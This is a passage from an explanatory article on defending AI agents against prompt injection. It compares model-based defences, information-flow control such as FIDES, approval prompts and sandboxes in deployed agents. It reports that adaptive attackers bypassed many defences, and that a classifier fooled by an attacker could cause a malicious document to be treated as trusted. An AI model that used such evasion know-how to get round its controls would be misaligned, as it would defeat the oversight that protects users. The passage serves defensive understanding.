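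*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that model-based defences can greatly reduce successful attacks and that system-level controls can be costly. It objects to relying on the model alone because instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, and a model that resists one wording of an attack may fail against another. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so they don't measure this weakness well. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and others in which attackers who adapted to the defence beat a combination of two training-based methods every time, and bypassed twelve other defences with similar ease.

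Better models also reduce how much usefulness an agent loses to flow control, as o1 did for FIDES, because they make better use of variables and quarantined models. Some loss would remain even with a perfect planner, which would still need an exception to follow instructions from an untrusted source.

How flow control compares with an unprotected agent depends on how often the unprotected agent must ask the user for approval. If it must ask before every consequential action, flow control saves the user work. But if people come to trust models enough to stop requiring approval, flow control no longer saves work and still prevents the agent from completing some tasks. Skipping approval without flow control might be acceptable for an assistant that books meetings. It is harder to justify for one that makes payments, because an attacker can send thousands of messages and needs only one to work.

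### What deployed agents use

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most widely deployed kinds of control in industry were requests for approval while the agent runs, which it found in 15 production systems, and settings that limit the agent's scope. Claude Code, for example, shows users proposed file changes, and Devin, another programming agent, asks users to approve its plan and later the finished code. Administrators of Cursor, a code editor with an agent, can allow an action, warn about it, require an extra check or forbid it.

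Claude Code also combines fixed permission rules and an optional operating-system sandbox with a model that assesses actions. The rules and the sandbox are close to classical access control. The model assesses cases the rules don't cover, but it isn't a deterministic monitor.

Flow control has started to reach developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The released version labels content as trusted or untrusted and records how private it is, and Microsoft says it checks these labels before a sensitive tool runs. The company also says that most agents in production still defend against prompt injection with a warning in the model's instructions or a handwritten list of permitted actions. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, and the release doesn't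 show how many developers have switched to FIDES.

Developers who switch to information-flow control have to supply the labels. Costa and colleagues could infer who was allowed to read an email from its sender and recipients, but many documents don't list their permitted readers. They suggest that a system might mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. FIDES would then enforce the label reliably, but if an attacker had fooled the classifier, it would treat a malicious document as trusted.
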